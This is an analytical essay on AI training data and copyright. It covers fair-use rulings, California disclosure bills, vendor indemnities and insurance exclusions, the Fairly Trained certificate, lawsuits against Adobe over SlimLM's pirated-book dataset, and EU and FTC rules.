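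The court sided with Thomson Reuters. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". The judges noted that Thomson Reuters was training its own products on the headnotes, and held that the absence of licences to outsiders didn't disprove a market. On this reasoning, an owner can have a training market even if it is the only one using the data. This part of the decision is the most likely to help large companies with data, since they can refuse to license it to rivals and still claim harm to the market for it.

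Mills's title overstates the ruling, though. By Brinsa's account, the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, so the court could probably have reached the same result without considering the market for training data. Ross's system wasn't generative, but lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reflects the copyright owners' view, while Authors Alliance thinks the decision does fair use a disservice. EFF had predicted that the appeals court probably wouldn't uphold the trial judge.

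Five months earlier, the same court had ruled the other way on market harm, holding that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of copyrighted safety standards. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the decision to the owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. Copyright owners in that court therefore need evidence of harm, such as a list of signed licences.

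The California judges in the generative AI cases accepted the circularity objection. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria refused to count the fees authors might have charged for training, and Judge Alsup had done the same in *Bartz*. Chhabria's theory of harm concerned a flood of competing books. It doesn't depend on anyone having bought a licence, so deals by other developers wouldn't strengthen it.

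The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report on training. It said that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences for that kind of work are available or likely to be feasible. Where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome, it said, there is no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use. The Office's views don't bind courts, but its test would make the loop depend on the type of material. News, stock photographs and recorded music already have sellers, so a start-up would struggle to argue that it couldn't have bought licences for them, whereas nobody sells a licence for millions of hobby blogs by unknown authors.

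The OpenAI litigation in New York may decide how strong the loop becomes, because the Texaco decision is binding there and the plaintiffs include newspapers, whose competitors have sold licences. A ruling for the newspapers on this ground would cost OpenAI money, but it has shown that it can buy licences. Companies that cannot buy them would have more to fear. Suno signed a licensing deal with Warner Music after the record companies sued it, whereas Ross went out of business.

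### California's AB 412

Lawmakers can create a similar problem by requiring records instead of licences. California's Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they know they used for training. Copyright owners could ask whether their works were included. The Assembly passed the bill that year, and the Senate held it over to 2026.

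EFF argued that the bill could crush start-ups and cement a monopoly for the largest technology companies. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, and no register lists every work and its owner. A developer with five employees can't find out who owns each of several million web pages. Google could hire people to try, or could buy licences instead. EFF thought the bill would still harm small developers after that summer's amendments.

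Bauer-Kahan and the artists' groups behind the bill replied that creators can't enforce their rights or negotiate a licence if they don't know who used their work. They also pointed out that the bill wouldn't require anyone to buy a licence and wouldn't settle whether training is fair use. Its burden would fall on developers that had chosen to use other people's work.

The burden on a small developer depends on what the law requires. Compiling a complete list of works and owners would be very hard for a small company. Checking whether a particular work is in a collection is much easier when the owner supplies a copy. Barmina and colleagues, an academic team, did a similar search when testing language models for copying. A law that only required developers to answer owners' requests would therefore probably not keep out many small developers, although large numbers of automated requests could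 change that.

Developers of licensed models, including Adobe and small companies like Bria, would already have many of the necessary records. The bill would favour developers whose training data has good provenance, and they aren't necessarily the largest firms. A small company that had trained on the web and kept poor records would be worst placed.

### How smaller firms can still compete

Bria and Moonvalley are evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Both sell models trained on licensed data, though neither started with a large library. They work in images and video, where a useful training set costs far less than it would for a general language model. They also depend on investors, so they show that a funded specialist can enter the market, but not that it can compete with Google.

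Collective licences could lower the cost further. One organisation grants permission for many creators at once, so a developer signs one contract instead of thousands. In September 2025 Stim, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, introduced a licence for AI companies whose fees include a share of their revenue. Payments that rise with sales suit a start-up better than a fixed fee. At 10% of revenue, for example, a company earning $1 million would pay $100,000 and one earning $1 billion would pay $100 million. A fixed fee of $25 million would be 25 times the first company's revenue but only 2.5% of the second's.

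Collective licences could also weaken developers' fair use defence. Texaco lost its fair use case partly because the clearing house had made permission easy to buy. If societies like Stim offered affordable training licences to everyone, a developer could no longer argue that licensing was impractical. Small companies would gain a cheap way to comply, but would find it harder to defend training without a licence. That seems a reasonable exchange if the fee rises with revenue, but a high minimum fee would leave them with a weaker defence and no affordable licence.

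Open datasets remove the licensing fee. Anyone can train on the Common Pile, but the resulting models are too far behind for a company trying to match the leading chatbots. No seller has promised that a free dataset's licence labels are right, and a start-up that uses the dataset still needs money to indemnify its customers.

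## Is a vendor's indemnity evidence that its model is safe?

Small vendors lose contracts when they can't afford an indemnity, partly because buyers treat the promise as a sign of quality, as they do with warranties. A car maker that offered ten years of free repairs would lose money if its cars kept breaking down, so the offer suggests that the cars are reliable. A business choosing an image generator might likewise assume that a vendor wouldn't offer to pay for infringement claims if it expected many of them.

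### Warranties as signals

A seller usually knows more about a product than the buyer does. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, both sell for the same price, and sellers of good products get nothing extra for their quality. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) considers two solutions to this problem.

Buyers can check some of a seller's claims later at no cost. If an honest seller says that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer assumes it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. This reasoning doesn't work for training data, because customers can't inspect the data.

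The second is a warranty. How well a car was built is hard to describe or check, but anyone can see whether it has broken down. A seller whose cars rarely break down can promise repairs more cheaply than a seller of bad cars. In a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence, which Grossman summarises, better firms therefore offer larger warranties, and buyers who know this can use the warranty to judge quality.

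Grossman's own model, which has one seller and cautious buyers, leads to a different result. The seller offers a complete warranty whether its product is good or bad, because buyers would take anything less as a sign that it was hiding poor quality. Buyers therefore can't learn the product's quality from the warranty, but they don't need to, because a complete warranty leaves them as well off when the product fails as when it works.

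If an indemnity covered every loss, AI customers wouldn't need to care how often a model infringed. But the indemnities vendors offer have caps and exclusions, and they don't cover destroyed packaging or a cancelled ad campaign. Customers still bear part of the risk, so they need to know how often the model infringes.

By Grossman's reasoning, customers should be suspicious of any vendor that offers less than full cover. But he assumes that buyers can't cause the failure themselves, whereas a customer's employee can do so by typing a toy's name into an image generator. Full cover would encourage moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm, so even a vendor with an excellent model would still want some exclusions.

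### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A second argument for indemnities comes from legal theory. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison, rather than calculate for themselves whether each precaution was worth its cost. They called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

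Calabresi and Hirschoff illustrate the problem with an accident that costs $100. The person who causes it could have prevented it for $5, and the victim could have prevented it for $50. Under the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the first person might do nothing and rely on the victim to act. The victim would then prevent the accident for $45 more than necessary.

The vendor is probably the cheapest cost avoider for the illustrator's claim against the retailer. It can protect all of its customers by removing duplicates from the training data and comparing new pictures with that data. The retailer would have to search for a matching book cover every time it generated a picture. The toy maker's claim is different because the retailer's staff know what the advertisement will sell and could recognise a famous bear at a glance.

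Some of the usual exclusions fit this test fairly well, because customers are best placed to check their own uploads and to decide whether to use a picture as a trademark. But excluding a picture because the customer cropped it makes little sense, since leaving it uncropped wouldn't have prevented the infringement.

The test is about who should pay, though, and applies equally to vendors with good and bad models. It gives a reason to expect an indemnity to make vendors more careful, but doesn't show that they already are.

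### What the promise costs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, and each year one of them faces a covered claim that costs $1 million. The indemnity costs the vendor $1 million a year, or $100 per customer. A careless vendor of the same size has five such claims a year, so the same indemnity would cost it $5 million a year, or $500 per customer.

Suppose also that either vendor would lose 500 customers without the promise, and that each customer brings in $5,000 of profit a year. The promise is worth $2.5 million a year in profit to either vendor. The careful vendor gains $1.5 million overall by making the promise. The careless vendor would lose $2.5 million overall, so it doesn't make the promise, and buyers can tell the two apart.

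An indemnity separates safe models from unsafe ones only if the unsafe vendor's expected cost is higher than what the promise earns in sales. That condition is easy to break:

| Change to the example | Careful vendor's yearly cost | Careless vendor's yearly cost | Who makes the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $5 million | Only the careful vendor |
| Claims are ten times rarer | $100,000 | $500,000 | Both |
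| Exclusions remove 80% of the cost | $200,000 | $1 million | Both |
| The vendor pays at most $10,000 per claim | $10,000 | $50,000 | Both |

The careless vendor has five times as many claims in every row, but any one of the changes makes the indemnity worthwhile for both vendors. Adobe applies the $10,000 cap to some Creative Cloud plans. Nobody outside the vendors knows the rate of claims, but the small number of public lawsuits against customers suggests that it is low.

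Exclusions can also remove the claims that would reveal a difference between two models. Suppose one model draws Mickey Mouse whenever a user asks and another always refuses. If both vendors' indemnities exclude output that the customer should have known was infringing, the first vendor pays almost nothing extra for its model's pictures of Mickey Mouse.

A vendor already in court over its training data can extend its indemnity to training claims at little extra cost. If it is spending $20 million to defend a lawsuit and a customer is sued on the same legal theory, defending the customer might cost only another $200,000, because the vendor already has the lawyers, expert witnesses and arguments. If the vendor wins its own case, the customer's case will probably fail too. If it loses, its own bill could be far larger than anything it owes customers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was 300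 times the careless vendor's yearly cost in the first row of the table. For the developers with the most disputed training data, this coverage may therefore be among the cheapest to add.

An indemnity also costs little for a vendor that couldn't honor it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with $3 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of facing $100 million in customer claims. Its customers' expected losses are $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $3 million, so the indemnity costs it an expected $30,000 a year.

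Warranties are also weaker evidence of quality when some buyers never claim. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Golding (1982) modelled a market in which only half the buyers claim when a product fails. A firm then improves its product only until the cost of a further improvement equals the warranty payment multiplied by the share of customers who claim. If the payment is $1,000 and half the buyers claim, each failure costs the firm an average of $500 in warranty payments. Many combinations of warranty and quality can persist in such a market. Golding also found that firms have no incentive to minimise the hassle of claiming.

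A retailer facing a lawsuit has a much stronger reason to claim on an indemnity than someone with a broken toaster has to claim on its warranty. But many disputes end with a demand letter, and Adobe's partner-model terms don't cover demand letters.

### Did the promise separate the vendors?

What happened in 2023 matches the rows of the table in which both vendors promise an indemnity. Within about six months of Adobe's announcement, four large developers of web-trained models had made similar promises. Customers could have used the promise to identify licensed models if it had been too expensive for developers of web-trained models to make, but that was the case for a few months at most.

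Indemnities did distinguish some vendors from others, since Midjourney's 2023 terms and Meta's Llama licence left the legal risk with users. But Meta's refusal to offer one probably has more to do with giving Llama away than with the model's quality.

Adobe's partner models are a better test, because the same company makes promises about models trained on different kinds of data. When Adobe added other companies' models to Firefly in 2025, Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* pointed out that Adobe couldn't vouch for output based on data it hadn't chosen. Adobe replied that customers tried out ideas with partner models and switched to its own models for production.

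Adobe nevertheless agreed to cover some Google and OpenAI models, and gave the cover automatically to existing customers on one Creative Cloud plan. It hadn't trained these models, so the cover can't be evidence that it had checked where their data came from. It left out Runway, which Creative Bloq had criticised for being vague about its training data. But Creative Bloq said in the same article that Google had scraped enormous amounts of web content, so Adobe doesn't seem to have chosen the models by how their developers got the data. It may have chosen Google and OpenAI because they are large companies that indemnify their own business customers.

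The terms of an indemnity are more informative than the fact that a vendor offers one. Adobe's indemnity is broader for its own models than for partner models, as one would expect if it thought its own were safer. But the narrower terms resemble those for its marketing software, so Adobe may simply have changed its standard contract.

Many vendors may also have made the promise because they correctly judged that their customers face little risk from output claims. The extraction studies suggest that ordinary users rarely get close copies by accident, even from web-trained models. The indemnities would then be evidence of low legal risk to the customer, but they would not be evidence about whether artists consented to the training, or about deepfakes, bias and the other harms that indemnities don't cover.

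### Do indemnities make vendors more careful?

The best reply is that an indemnity can be useful without revealing the model's quality, because it gives the vendor a reason to improve the model. A vendor that pays for infringing output will add filters to limit what it owes. Microsoft's indemnity fits this account because its conditions make some customers take precautions they might otherwise have skipped.

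Microsoft cited its existing filters as a reason for the promise, though, so at least some of them can't have been a response to it. Vendors also have other reasons to filter, since copyright holders can sue them directly, as the studios suing Midjourney have done.

An indemnity gives a vendor less reason to add filters when it costs little to honor. Suppose the careless vendor in the table could halve its claims with a filter that costs $400,000 a year. In the first row the filter saves $2.5 million, so the vendor buys it. If claims are ten times rarer, the filter saves only $250,000, and with the $10,000 cap it saves $25,000. In either case the vendor would do better to pay the claims than to buy the filter.

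Sony AI's tests suggest that indemnities give vendors little incentive to stop their models from drawing famous characters. Google's and OpenAI's models still drew them readily more than two years after both companies began indemnifying customers. However, both indemnities exclude deliberate infringement, and a customer who publishes such a picture should know that it probably infringes, so the indemnities would cost the companies little for these pictures.

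### What insurers do with the same risk

An insurer's decisions are better evidence of what informed outsiders think of the risk than a software company's indemnity is. An insurer mainly sells promises to pay and loses money if it charges too little for them, while an indemnity is a small part of a software company's deal.

Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and "personal and advertising injury". The last category normally includes infringing someone's copyright in an advertisement, so a standard policy might have covered the retailer against the illustrator. Trout (2025) reported in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, including copyright violations. He warned that this could change quickly if insurers began excluding such losses.

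They did so almost immediately. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three exclusions available for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each one removes:

| Verisk form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
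| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and finished work |

Either of the first two would remove the retailer's cover for the illustrator's claim. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

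By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states, or about 48 per state. These are filings rather than policies, so the count alone doesn't show that exclusions have reached customers' policies, as the title of Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, suggests they may have. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. Rosanes also reported that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available to fill the gap in cover.

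The exclusions don't prove that AI models are dangerous, because insurers avoid risks they can't price. Trout notes that in the 2010s some insurers discovered that their older policies covered cyberattack losses nobody had considered. Concern about similar unintended coverage of AI losses, or "silent AI," seems to be behind the new wording.

But the exclusions weaken the case that a licensed model is an obviously safer purchase. Verisk describes the forms as applying to generative AI in general, with no exception for licensed training data. If insurers were confident that a Firefly picture was much less likely to infringe than one from a web-trained model, one of them could win business by continuing to cover Firefly users. Standard wording doesn't capture every difference in risk, though, and insurers may not have had time to study this one.

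CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. This seems too strong so far, since an exclusion can't discourage a company that hasn't noticed it. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies evidence to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many businesses have lost AI cover without knowing it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) likewise reports that most clients haven't checked.

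### Specialist cover and its conditions

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American ones remain focused on exclusions. New companies also specialise in AI cover. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with audits against a standard for AI systems.

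An insurer can reduce moral hazard in ways that a software vendor rarely does. Trout's list includes making customers pay part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, monitoring what they do, and refusing cover to those who don't follow set practices. An insurer covering the retailer's advertisements could require the retailer to use only approved generators, keep its prompts, and search for similar pictures before publishing. It could also charge a higher premium for a riskier generator, which would give the retailer a reason to ask about the model that a free indemnity doesn't.

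To set those conditions, insurers need to know which precautions work. Cyber insurance offers a hopeful example. In the 2010s, insurers were nervous about covering attacks they couldn't assess, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits this with making precautions such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard in the industry. But Kenneally, who has a product to sell, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cyber checklist.

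### Does insurance make companies safer?

Researchers disagree about whether insurance reduces harm after allowing for moral hazard. In an article published by the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that it does. They say government regulators generally don't have better information than insurers and aren't paid for performance. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a strong reason to study it.

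Trout notes that car insurers have paid for research into safer vehicles, and cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies without enough assets to pay for an accident took less care, and that compulsory insurance could help. But Trout also notes that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and that some have encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical that liability and insurance will work for AI.

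Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare catastrophes caused by the leading AI developers, and proposes requiring them to buy it, ideally from a single specialised insurer. He expects much less from insurance against small, frequent harms, such as a model reproducing someone's copyrighted material. He argues that liability and market pressure already give companies reasons to prevent these harms, so insurers have less to add. His employer sells AI insurance, which makes his doubts about this kind of cover more credible.

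His argument works less well for an illustrator who can't afford to sue. If nobody makes a claim, the vendor and its insurer pay nothing and have no financial reason to prevent further copying.

Trout does see a role for insurers in certifying products, because they are outsiders who lose money if their judgement is wrong. For a business choosing an image generator, the most useful evidence would be a difference in insurance premiums. Suppose an insurer charged the retailer $2,000 a year for cover when it used Firefly and $10,000 when it used a web-trained model, with the same limits and exclusions. The gap would reflect the insurer's estimate of how much safer Firefly was. No insurer seems to have published such a comparison.

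## Who checks the claim, and how does that compare with regulation?

A business choosing an image generator can't yet compare insurance premiums, but it can ask whether anyone other than the vendor has looked at the training data. The best-known certificate for training data comes from Fairly Trained, a nonprofit launched in January 2024 by Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI employee.

### What the Fairly Trained certificate tests

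Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* lists four acceptable kinds of training data:

- data that someone with the necessary rights supplied under a contract, explicitly for training
- data under an open licence that suits the intended use
- data in the public domain everywhere in the world
- data that the developer owns outright

The company must also investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of what it used for each model. A developer that relies on fair use can't qualify. The requirement that public-domain material be in the public domain worldwide is stricter than it sounds, because copyright terms differ between countries.

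The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on or uses to make synthetic data. This covers the main way web-trained material gets back into supposedly clean collections. On a plain reading, the rules would exclude CommonCanvas, whose captions came from a model trained on web images, and Firefly, if Adobe still trains it on contributors' Midjourney pictures. Firefly might also fail the contract requirement, since Adobe's contributors agreed to "new features and services" but not explicitly to AI training.

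Fairly Trained checks a company's claims through a written submission. It may ask for more information, and it re-evaluates the certificate every year. The published process doesn't mention inspecting the data or testing the model. Fairly Trained says in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that it expects companies to report changes to their practices.

The fees suggest how much checking is possible. A company with less than $100,000 in revenue pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, and one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. Newton-Rex told VentureBeat at the launch that the fees were meant to cover costs and that the organisation had no other funding. Even if 13 companies paid the top rate, the annual fees would come to $78,000, which wouldn't pay for a search through a billion images.

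Low fees limit Fairly Trained's incentive to approve weak applications for the money, but it doesn't appear to have an outside body checking its work. By contrast, Germany's national accreditation body audits FLOCERT, which certifies Fairtrade goods, every year, according to FLOCERT's *Our Approach to Credibility*.

Fairly Trained's certificate covers only consent. Fairly Trained doesn't require a particular payment, reasoning that rights holders who can refuse can also bargain. It also accepts a licence from a stock library or record label as consent, without asking whether each photographer or musician agreed. This leaves out a lot, since a stock library can hold a valid licence from contributors who can't opt out and earn a few cents per picture. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this and says it doesn't mean to end the debate.

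Nor does the certificate cover output, so a certified image model could still draw Mickey Mouse.

Nine companies, including Bria, held Fairly Trained certificates at the launch. By December 2025 the list had 13 names, but Bria was no longer on it. That doesn't show that Bria changed its data, because a company can stop renewing. Twelve of the 13 make music or other audio products, and the other is KL3M, the language-model project that left out Wikipedia because of its licence terms. Adobe wasn't on the list either. When VentureBeat asked about Adobe in 2024, Newton-Rex declined to comment on models he hadn't certified. Customers can't tell whether Adobe would fail the test or has seen no reason to take it.

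Fairly Trained also certifies single models inside a larger product. An image generator may combine one model that interprets the prompt, another that produces the picture in compressed form and a third that converts it into the final image, each trained on different data. According to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, a company with this certificate must tell users which parts are certified and which aren't. Jen, a music generator, and Kits AI, which makes voice tools, were the first to receive it under the new rules. When a vendor says it trained on licensed pictures, customers could usefully ask what text its prompt-reading model learned from, because the claim doesn't cover that.

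### The lawsuits against Adobe

A company can license the data for one product and not for another, as Newton-Rex pointed out in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. Authors now accuse Adobe of doing that in lawsuits over SlimLM, a series of small language models designed to help with documents on phones. The lawsuits aren't about Firefly, and their claims are so far only allegations.

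Adobe's researchers reported training SlimLM on a public dataset called SlimPajama. In *Kleiner v. Adobe Inc* (2026), the business writer Arthur Kleiner traces SlimPajama back through several earlier collections. Someone copied about 196,640 books from the pirate site Bibliotik and released them in 2020 as Books3. Together AI included Books3 in a larger dataset, RedPajama, in April 2023. Two months later the chip company Cerebras published SlimPajama, a shortened version of RedPajama. Cerebras had "cleaned" the data of errors and duplicates, but not of unlicensed books.

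Five lawsuits followed within about six months:

| Filed | Who sued | Whom they sued | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2025 | Elizabeth Lyon, author | Adobe | Adobe trained SlimLM on pirated books |
| February 9, 2026 | Arthur Kleiner, author | Adobe | The same |
| April 24, 2026 | SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust, shareholder | Directors and officers | They let Adobe build its AI on pirated material |
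| May 18, 2026 | Molly Tanzer, novelist | Adobe | Adobe used pirated books for SlimLM and for Nvidia's Nemotron models |
| June 16, 2026 | Hirschberger and others, shareholders | Directors and officers | They misled investors about the training data |

Lyon's suit has one count, direct copyright infringement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025). In TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work*, Adobe says it used an open-source dataset released by Cerebras. That seems to concede that Adobe chose the dataset, and it is a weak defence on its own because Cerebras couldn't grant rights to other people's books. Adobe will probably also argue fair use, but the pirated source could hurt that argument, since Judge Alsup accepted Anthropic's training as fair use but refused to excuse its pirated library.

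Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is hearing both Lyon's and Kleiner's cases, and the two authors have combined their complaints. Adobe has filed its answer, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Lyon v. Adobe* found "no surprises" in it. After an answer, a case normally moves on to the exchange of evidence. Her decision to hear the two cases together was procedural, and no court seems to have ruled on the substance of any of the five suits.

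In *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026), Tanzer argues that by paying contributors for Firefly's training images, Adobe admits it has to compensate the people whose work it uses. Her argument is overstated, since Adobe calls the payment a bonus and says its contract already allowed the training. But the payments could help authors show that a market for training data exists, which matters to the fair use defence. A vendor that licenses data for one model may therefore find it harder to justify not licensing it for the next.

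Tanzer's claim about SlimLM is stronger than her claim about Nemotron, which she says Adobe helped Nvidia develop. The SlimLM claim rests on a dataset that Adobe's own researchers named. For Nemotron, she infers that the books came from a pirate library because there is no public sign that either company licensed millions of books. Naming the data made Adobe easier to sue, which gives other developers a reason to describe their data less precisely.

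### When the marketing claim reaches investors

The shareholders' suits are derivative actions, in which investors sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The pension fund's suit is the first of its kind over AI training at a public company, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Consolidated copyright complaint v. Adobe in Lyon lawsuit filed*. In *SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust v. Narayen* (2026), the fund accuses Adobe's directors and officers of breaching their duties, wasting company assets and misleading shareholders. It cites Adobe's code of conduct, which requires employees to confirm the company's rights before copying books or databases.

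The June suit concerns the marketing more directly. The plaintiffs say Adobe's officers made misleading statements in 2024 and 2025 about "commercially safe" models, according to Courthouse News extracts reposted in *Investors sue Adobe execs over AI copyright statements* (highplainsdem, 2026). Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026) reports that they object to the claim that Adobe trained its models on licensed and public-domain content. Tech Jack Solutions' *Adobe Shareholder Suit Targets Firefly's "Commercially Safe" AI Claims as Securities Fraud* singles out the words "licensed, commercially safe", which it says Adobe used to describe Firefly.

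The case looks weakest here because the statements were about Firefly, but the dataset belongs to SlimLM, and there doesn't seem to be any public evidence that Adobe used SlimPajama for Firefly. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that investors took the claim to cover all of Adobe's AI. How well that works depends on Adobe's exact wording. A claim about "our AI models" would be harder to defend than "Firefly is trained on licensed content", which could be true whatever happened with SlimLM.

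The shareholders also have to link the training data to a loss. Adobe's closing share price fell about 25%, from $354.66 the day after Lyon sued to $264.67 the day after Kleiner did. The pension fund blames the copyright suits and says that Shantanu Narayen's departure as chief executive was linked to a failed AI strategy. But Bloomberg's *Adobe CEO to Step Down in Face of Investor Concerns Over AI* (2026) attributed the resignation to investors' deep doubts about whether Adobe could thrive in the AI era, and said Narayen would stay until the company found a successor. A few authors' claims over a small model are unlikely to explain most of the fall in the share price.

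Derivative suits face high hurdles. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, expects Adobe's side to argue that the shareholders should have asked the board to sue before doing so themselves, and that courts shouldn't second-guess business decisions. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* repeats law professor Ann Lipton's description of the early suits against Adobe and Microsoft as possible "feelers." Even a weak suit gives directors a personal reason to ask what "licensed" covers before marketing uses the word.

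### The European Union's rules

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including where owners have reserved their rights against automated copying. The company must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, wherever the training took place. Older models have until August 2, 2027. Free, open-weight models aren't exempt from either duty.

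The summary is public, so artists can read it without a contract with the developer. The template calls for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but allows a general description of many private purchases. That is why Adobe could leave its suppliers unnamed in its Firefly summary. A developer must also keep a copyright policy, but doesn't have to publish it in full.

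The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Adobe, with more than $20 billion a year in revenue, the maximum would be over $600 million. But under recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office shouldn't assess the training data work by work. An official can penalise a missing or plainly inadequate summary, but isn't expected to find out whether the fruit seller's photographer owned her picture.

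Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to:

- put their copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it
- avoid getting around paywalls, and leave out known piracy sites, when they crawl the web
- follow machine-readable instructions that tell crawlers to stay away
- use safeguards against infringing output and forbid infringing uses in their terms
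- give copyright owners a contact point for complaints

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act. Unlike the Fairly Trained certificate, the chapter covers output, though it doesn't set a maximum rate of infringement or require a company to publish its test results. The commitments on piracy sites and paywalls apply to crawling by a signatory or on its behalf, so a developer that downloads a ready-made collection such as SlimPajama would have to rely on its general policy to catch pirated or paywalled material.

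SlimLM may fall outside these rules altogether. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, or pictures or video from text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Suppose a phone-sized model had one billion parameters and Adobe trained it once on all 627 billion tokens of SlimPajama:

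6 × 10^9 × 6.27 × 10^11 ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 operations

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but a model's size is a poor guide to whether its training books came from a pirate site.

### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no size threshold. It took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that developers have released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must identify the sources or owners of the data and say whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt. If Adobe put SlimLM into products that the public uses, as the authors allege,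 the law would probably apply to it.

Nobody approves the summary before the developer posts it, and the law doesn't name an enforcer or a penalty. Public prosecutors could probably use California's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts would have to decide what counts as one violation, since the total would be trivial if they counted one web page and large if they counted every user. Because the summary only has to be "high-level", developers can also give vague answers. AB 412, by contrast, proposed letting copyright owners ask about their own works.

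xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel the company to speak. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument has some force for the exact mixture of data and how a developer filters it. It has much less for the fact that a collection includes pirated books.

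### Advertising law

No US federal law requires developers to say what they trained on, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids them to deceive people if they do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect a purchase. An advertiser also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules protect business customers as well as consumers.

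The FTC has already acted on a claim about training data. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the tool worked properly only on academic writing. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but a test on general writing found 53%. The company settled, agreeing not to make such claims without evidence.

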